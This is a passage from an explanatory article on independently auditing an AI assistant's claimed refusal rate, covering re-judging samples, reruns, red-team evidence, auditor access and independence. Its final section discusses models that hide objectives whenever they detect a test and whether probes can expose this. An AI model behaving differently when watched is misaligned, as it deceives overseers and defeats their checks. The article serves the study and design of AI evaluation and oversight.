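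A developer may have an innocent reason to discard a test run, such as a server failure, so the auditor asks for a list of discarded runs with the date and reason for each decision. The developer could still leave runs off this list, so the auditor looks for missing ones by checking the run numbers assigned by the test software, checking records of computing use, and asking the staff who did the testing what they remember.

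With the list complete, the auditor recomputes the rate from the raw log, which should contain 500 different requests, with one answer and one verdict for each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why the unit of counting matters, using Anthropic's report on an old model, Claude 2. Anthropic sent the model 328 requests, sampled five answers to each and reported four requests as failures, a rate of 1.2% per request. The rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640), and readers can't work out the exact figure. In a preliminary review of nine published documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact total.

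### Re-judging 100 of the 490 "refusals"

So far the auditor has checked only the developer's arithmetic. To check the judge, the auditor draws 100 of the 490 "refusals" at random and mixes them with the ten flagged answers, so that the two people reading them can't tell how the judge marked each one. They sort the answers by the agreed definition and find three breaches among the 100 "refusals".

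At a rate of three in 100, the judge would have missed about 15 breaches among the other 490 requests. If the ten recorded breaches are all real, the assistant failed on about 25 of the 500 requests, so its refusal rate is about 95%. The judge would then have caught only ten of those 25 breaches.

Fifteen is a rough estimate, because three breaches are very few to calculate from. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 100 runs from about 1% to 8.5%, which leaves a wide range for the refusal rate:

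| | Fewest breaches | Estimate | Most breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of "refusals" that are breaches** | 1% | 3% | 8.5% |
| **Missed breaches among the 490** | 5 | 15 | 41 |
| **All breaches, with the ten recorded** | 15 | 25 | 51 |
| **Refusal rate** | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Even the best case is below 98%. Before the test, the developer set a release threshold of 475 refusals. The estimate is also 475, so the auditor can't tell whether the assistant met the threshold. If the expert is right that only four of the ten recorded breaches contain usable instructions, the estimate rises to about 96%.

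The simplest remedy is to read the other 390 answers. At two minutes each, this takes one person 13 hours, and it removes the sampling error but not the reader's mistakes. Sampling makes more sense for a test with tens of thousands of answers. The auditor can then read extra answers about weapons or other severe harms, as long as the final calculation gives each type of harm its proper weight.

### Reruns, new tests and repairs

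Next, the auditor sends a random 100 of the 500 requests to the tested build again, with the same settings and the same judge. If the records are accurate, the judge should flag about two answers, and up to five would be unsurprising. Twenty flagged answers would suggest that the developer had used a different system prompt or filter from the one in its records. A rerun this small can't distinguish a 98% rate from a 96% one, but it takes little effort.

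The auditor also writes 300 new requests on the same six types of harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies commit not to keep an auditor's test material or train on it without consent. If the assistant refuses far fewer of the new requests, the developer may have trained it on the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Sending both sets to another company's model helps separate these explanations, because that model should also refuse fewer of the new requests if they are harder. The auditor reports jailbreaks and repeated attempts separately, since the developer's claim doesn't cover them.

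The auditor checks repairs by picking entries that the developer has closed or accepted in the vulnerability log and trying new wordings on the public assistant, since a repair protects users only once it is released. For RT-007, the phishing finding, the developer's testers found that one of 40 new wordings still worked after the second repair. If ten of the auditor's 40 work, the developer probably worded its retests too much like the original request.

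The final step is to write down what the auditor did not check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes a separate "assurance record" of who did the evaluation, what access they had, how they handled conflicts of interest and which evidence others can inspect. The auditor's statement on the 98% claim could read:

"We confirmed that the judge marked 490 of 500 answers as refusals. We read 100 of these and found three breaches. We estimate a refusal rate of 95% (range 90% to 97%) for single plain requests in English to the 3 March build. We did not test other languages or long conversations. The developer did not show us its records of computing use, so we can't rule out further runs."

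If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. They also want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and to expire when any of those conditions changes materially. If an assistant's filters change every few weeks, the 95% figure might be valid for less time than the audit took.

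### The access that each step needs

An outsider with an ordinary account can do only a small part of this work.

| Step | Access | What the auditor can't say without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fix the claim** | Staff who wrote the model report | What the developer meant by "refusal" |
| **Match the systems** | Public interface, tested build, release records | Whether the result applies to customers |
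| **List all runs** | Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer picked its best run |
| **Recompute the rate** | Raw logs | Whether the total is right |
| **Re-judge a sample** | Raw logs with full answers | Whether the "refusals" are refusals |
| **Rerun a sample** | Tested build with the original settings | Whether the result is repeatable |
| **Add new tests** | Public interface; unfiltered model | Whether the model or its filter does the refusing |
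| **Retest repairs** | Vulnerability log; old and new builds | Whether a repair stops more than the original wording |
| **State the gaps** | Records of what the developer withheld | How much the audit left out |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three levels, which they believe match the meanings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. At AL1, evaluators send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model. At AL2, they get substantial information and some view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and can examine and retrain the whole model.

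Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss real dangers, producing false negatives. Testing time also matters. UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while other evaluators have had more than 20 working days.

The AL access levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, and checking the 98% refusal claim requires a different mix of access. A refusal rate describes the model's answers, so the 500 saved answers are more useful to this auditor than the model's internal workings. A developer could offer AL3 access to the model and still make the claim impossible to check by withholding one log file.

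Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels apply to a company's safety practices as a whole, and the group describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Problems the auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
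| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; favourable results picked from several; a deployed model that differs from the audited one |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources |

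At AAL-1, auditors can query several versions of a model and switch its filters off, so they could do the reruns and new tests. They largely accept the company's statements without checking them. Auditors don't get samples of testing logs or records of computing use until AAL-2, so an AAL-1 auditor might never see the three missed breaches unless the developer volunteered the log. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. Some of them work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, which would gain from a larger market for audits.

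### Secrecy and cost

Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can disable filters or retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry ideas from one to another.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, noting that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A developer can let evaluators use a model through an interface without handing over the model itself. It can also issue temporary accounts, record what evaluators do and show the most sensitive documents only on site.

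These precautions seem adequate for the 98% claim, because an auditor can read 500 answers in a locked room. It is harder to inspect a large model's internals without exposing them. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and UK AISI of secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. So far, the trial has covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

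Some precautions also weaken the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed letting company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers could learn which weaknesses the evaluators look for, and a ban on parallel work would leave fewer qualified people available. Reuters also quotes a source who says that trade secrets can overlap with information about a model's risk, so the two sides argue over redactions.

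Audits also take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, which would shorten negotiations. A small developer may still be unable to afford an AAL-1 audit. It could instead pay for a check of one published claim, which mostly requires the log, the tested build and a few days of reading. It should then describe the result as a check of that claim, not as a safety audit.

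### Who pays, and who controls the report

Official rules still rarely provide for independent checks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions doing both.

AEF-1, a standard by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025) for the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Brundage and colleagues, it also requires that evaluators' payment not depend on the result, that they disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and that they be free to choose their own methods.

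An auditor that meets the payment condition can still worry about losing the next contract if its report is unwelcome. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet such a limit with so few large developers to audit. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company they audit.

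Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, initially hosted by the Frontier Model Forum. This would make auditors less dependent on a single client. But the Forum's members are the companies being audited, so the fund would also need independent people to choose the auditors.

Outsiders can rarely check whether an evaluation met such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to analyse real evaluation projects but had to infer independence from outward signs because the contracts were confidential.

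Who controls publication matters at least as much as who pays the auditor. If the hypothetical developer could approve the auditor's text, it could keep the auditor's confirmation of the 490 of 500 figure and delete the finding of three breaches in 100. The published text would be true but would mislead readers.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve whole reports, but redacts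 confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

Two METR publications show how much the terms can vary. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Reuters reports that in a later pilot by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, OpenAI received a full private report, the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

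A fair contract would limit redactions to harmful instructions and working attacks. It would also let the auditor state how much the developer removed and whether this affected the conclusions.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the audit had gone better, and nobody had found a single breach in 500 answers. Kaur calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, a failure rate of *p* and a failure rate half as high. A clean result over *n* independent requests favours the lower rate by a factor of:

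((1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p))^n

The factor depends heavily on how rare the failure is. The right-hand column gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean answers that would favour the lower rate by ten to one:

| Failure rates compared | What 500 clean answers show | Clean answers needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 12 to 1 for the lower rate | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
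| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 1.003 to 1 | 460,514 |

A test of 500 requests therefore gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur assumes that a test could feasibly include at most 100,000 requests, which is too few for the last row. Such rates still matter for a popular assistant. If it received a million harmful requests a day, a failure rate of 0.001% would mean ten harmful answers daily.

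A clean test can tell an auditor more than a test with one failure, contrary to the common view. When Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 requests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. For rates below about 0.13%, the run with one failure carries more. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the system can give the harmful answer, which no number of refusals can rule out.

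The choice of "half as high" is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the main conclusion. Comparing *p* with zero would only halve the number of requests needed. The judge makes a much bigger difference. With ten failures in 500, the evidence favours a failure rate of 2% over 4% by about 24 to 1. If the auditor reads all 490 "refusals" and confirms 15 more breaches, the evidence favours 4% by almost 1,900 to 1. Kaur acknowledges that the calculation applies to failures as the judge counts them, so an auditor should use it only after checking the judge.

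The method also works for red teams that adapt their attacks. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. A strong system is then nine times as likely as a weak one to withstand the team, so if the team fails to break a new system, that is evidence the system is strong. If the team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is not evidence either way, despite its high success rate. Kaur counts the team's whole campaign as one trial because each attack depends on those before it.

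To use this reasoning, an auditor has to know how good the red team is. Kaur recommends a positive control, a system that testers know to be vulnerable. The invented developer's 3 March build, with its phishing weakness, can serve as one. If the auditor's red team attacks that build without seeing the log and misses the weakness, its failure to find one in the new build means little. The other half of the calculation is harder because it requires a system known to be strong, and UK AISI's experts had broken every system they tested. Kaur concedes that this figure is difficult to estimate, and the 90% and 10% are only illustrations.

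### Properties that a model could hide

Kaur's calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this assumption fails where governments most need assurance. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control, but testers see only what the model does. A model that hides an objective whenever it detects a test produces the same test results as a model without one, so no number of clean results can verify that a model has no hidden objective.

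They call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about a particular ability or robustness under specified conditions. The 98% claim, with its build, requests and number of attempts spelled out, is one of these narrower claims.

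For the harder claims, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model, and their proposed trial concerns refusals. A developer claims, for example, that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside the refusal rate, it supplies three results:

- a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request should trigger the refusal;
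- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusal;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier repeats each of these checks in a secure enclave, compares the results with minimum scores that the developer can't lower, and publishes the outcome even if a check fails.

Some evidence suggests that such methods can work. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, most of the answers the probes flagged would be honest.

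The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence could be just as fragile, since a probe may give repeatable results without detecting what matters. They reply that agreement between three methods is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verifier follows the developer's own code and a developer could train a model to do well on all three. They concede the risk of gaming and say that if the trial fails, governments should demand narrower claims. Current enclaves also can't run the full procedure on the largest models.

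Other critics say that better tests, combined with structured safety arguments, are enough, as they are in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. Some researchers would rather design controls that limit the damage a misaligned model can do. Seth and Sankarapu regard these controls as a complement, because they don't show what a model is inclined to do.

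Their survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments is weaker than their core argument, which doesn't depend on it. They checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, and the survey ends before Illinois passed its audit requirement. They say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Until then, an auditor can sign a statement about how an assistant answered a defined set of requests, but should decline to certify that the assistant has no hidden tendency to help attackers.
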